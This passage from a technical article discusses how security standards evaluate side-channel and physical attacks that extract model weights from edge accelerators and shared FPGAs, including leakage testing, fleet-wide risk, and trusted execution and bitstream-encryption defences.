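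O'Donoghue argues that people use the smartcard method for products it was never meant for, because there are few accepted alternatives. Smartcards often share secret keys, run simple software and are hard to update. Connected devices usually have individual keys and receive regular updates, and remote attacks on them are a greater concern than physical ones. The number of sample devices and the difficulty of opening a chip's package both affect a smartcard's score, but they hardly matter for a remote attacker.

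An edge accelerator shares features with both connected devices and smart cards. It runs complex software and receives updates, as a connected device does. A company also often loads the same secret model onto every unit, much as a card issuer might use one key for many cards.

### Model weights and co-tenants in the standards

A developer can name model weights as an asset to protect in a Common Criteria evaluation, but the general method gives evaluators little help in rating attacks on them. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, a proposal for a new international standard, argues that evaluators cannot apply the existing points table to deep learning without changes or more guidance.

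The proposed standard would rewrite the five factors in terms that machine-learning researchers use, such as white-box and black-box access, the number of queries and the GPU time an attack needs. It would also help evaluators decide which research to read. According to the proposal, about 2,750 papers from 2022 to 2024 have "adversarial attacks" in the title, far too many to check during an evaluation that should take a few months.

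However, the proposal focuses on image recognition and inputs designed to fool it, such as a sticker that makes an automated checkout identify an expensive item as a cheap one. It does not discuss attacks by a co-tenant or the theft of weights through emissions. The standard was still a working draft in March 2026, according to the responsible committee's *Liaison Statement* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, 2026). The committee had also begun a separate standard on evaluating AI functions.

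Co-tenants are harder to fit into these methods. The closest match in the smartcard document is a malicious application that tries to get data or run code belonging to another application on the same card. That attack exploits a failure of software isolation, whereas tenants on an FPGA can affect each other through the power supply even if their data are perfectly separated.

Common Criteria's 2022 manual recognises that an attacker can measure timing over a network, but assumes that attacks through power consumption need someone near the device. AmpereBleed and the experiments on shared FPGAs contradict this. An evaluator who relied on the manual's assumption might dismiss every power attack on a server in a locked room, including one by a program or circuit already running on that server.

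The same committee is studying whether its idea of a product to evaluate still works for cloud systems, AI and processors built from FPGA logic. A shared accelerator raises this problem because the risk to one tenant depends on which other tenants the operator places on the same hardware. A certificate for the chip alone cannot establish that risk.

### What a leakage test measures

Before attempting an attack, researchers often test whether a device's signal depends on its data at all. They record two groups of traces, for example while a language model generates two different words, and compare the groups at every moment with Welch's t-test:

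t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the groups' average signals, s₁ and s₂ their standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of traces. By convention, a value of t above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as detectable leakage. Alhalawani and colleagues' measurements consistently passed this threshold, which showed that the traces contained leakage worth attacking.

The result depends on how many traces the researchers collect. If the two groups' averages differ by 1% of their shared standard deviation, t is about 0.7 with 10,000 traces in each group, and the device seems not to leak. With a million traces in each, t is about 7 and the device fails. A claim that a device passed is therefore meaningless unless it includes the number of traces.

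Long recordings create the opposite problem. Even without a leak, t crosses the threshold by chance at about seven samples in every million. Each of Alhalawani and colleagues' traces has about 11.25 million samples, so around 76 could cross by chance if the samples were independent. A single crossing in such a long trace would therefore be weak evidence of a leak, and their successful attack is much stronger evidence.

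A detectable difference may also not be enough to recover anything useful. Horvath and colleagues detected a difference between fixed and random inputs in an RTX 4090's emissions measured from a distance, but could not read any words. The leakage test does not involve identifying a weight, dealing with later layers or working without a trigger, so failing it does not show how much effort extraction would take.

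Passing a leakage test does not rule out extraction. The basic test compares average measurements at one point in time, while some attacks combine several points or use a different signal. The masked accelerator ModuloNET, for example, passed its leakage tests, but an attack that used the effects of heat later succeeded against it.

Researchers have to carry out an attack, or estimate from partial results, to measure how much effort it takes. Oesch and colleagues want a common way to report how accurately an attacker recovers a model, how many queries and traces this takes and how much overhead the defence adds. They also distinguish between extracting the weights and building a model that behaves the same way, because a defence may prevent only one of these.

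### What one captured device reveals about the others

Oesch and colleagues recommend asking what an attacker can get from a single device, and then what that makes possible against the rest of the fleet. The second answer depends on what the devices have in common.

| Taken from one device | Consequence for the other devices |
|---|---|
| Weights of a model that all devices share | The attacker has every device's model |
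| A password or key that all devices share | The attacker may be able to access or impersonate all of them |
| A key unique to that device | No direct access, but the attacker may be able to repeat the method |
| One user's prompt | Other users' prompts stay private |
| The location of weak memory cells | Little, because the cells differ between chips |

A model shared by a whole fleet is like the master key in ENISA's smartcard method. If an attacker finds a key common to all cards while developing the attack, exploitation earns no points, because there is nothing left to extract. Similarly, a thief who wants a company's model needs to succeed on only one camera, so the average time for ten cameras is irrelevant.

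How long the secret stays valuable also matters. ENISA compares a card whose individual key the issuer blocks within days with one containing a key used throughout the system. An attack that takes a week is useless against the first card, but an attack on the second may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. A company can block a stolen camera from its network, but the thief can still use any model weights extracted from it.

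Giving each device a slightly different model could limit the damage. Developers can vary the training data, the architecture or the random numbers used at the start of training, though training, checking and updating many models would cost more. Doctored inputs also often work on more than one model, so models with different weights may still share weaknesses. Oesch and colleagues propose testing this defense by extracting models from several devices, using them to design attacks, and trying those attacks on devices the attacker has not seen. They would repeat the test with different numbers of captured devices.

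A developer can also change the stored weights without changing what the model does. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In these networks, a developer can multiply the weights entering a neuron by ten and divide those leaving it by ten. For an input of 4 and weights of 2 and 3, the output is ReLU(4 × 2) × 3 = 24 before the change and ReLU(4 × 20) × 0.3 = 24 after it.

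A device could choose new factors each time it starts, which would make it harder to average measurements across restarts. An attacker could still collect many traces between restarts. Rounding may also alter the results in models with 8-bit weights. Because the network behaves exactly as before, a doctored image that fools one device will still fool the others.

### What trusted execution environments and bitstream encryption cover

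A trusted execution environment can check a device before it receives the key to decrypt the model's weights. In this check, called remote attestation, the device proves that it is running approved software.

Edge devices usually have too little protected memory for a whole network. DarkneTZ, which Oesch and colleagues discuss, therefore protects only selected layers and leaves the rest exposed. Protecting those layers makes it harder to find out whether a particular person's data were used in training. Another system, TEESlice, separates the public and private parts of a model before training, because its designers showed that attackers could get around earlier defences by using the public model on which a private one is based.

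Using an accelerator also leaves a gap in protection. Slalom sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary accelerator and checks the results inside the protected region. It can also hide the user's inputs from the accelerator, but not the weights. Attestation that covers only the processor gives no assurance about the accelerator beside it.

Encrypting an FPGA's bitstream protects the circuit design while it is in storage and on its way to the chip. If the chip also authenticates the bitstream, an attacker cannot replace it with an altered one. Neither measure stops the running circuit from leaking information through its power use or emissions.

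Bitstream protection can also fail. In 2020, researchers published Starbleed, an attack that broke bitstream encryption and authentication on two older families of Xilinx FPGAs. The attacker needed access only to the interface that loads the bitstream. Other families may not have the same flaw, so an evaluator has to check the particular chip.

Oesch and colleagues say that any claim that a trusted execution environment resists someone holding the device should name the physical attacks that were tested, prevented or left out. A claim of bitstream encryption should likewise specify what is encrypted, because it may cover the circuit file but not the weights. For example, a camera's developer might claim that the weights stay secret from all other software on the device and that a laboratory tested faults caused by the processor's power controls. The developer should also say that nobody tested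 electromagnetic measurement or probes on the memory wiring, so that a buyer who puts the camera in a public place knows to restrict access to it.
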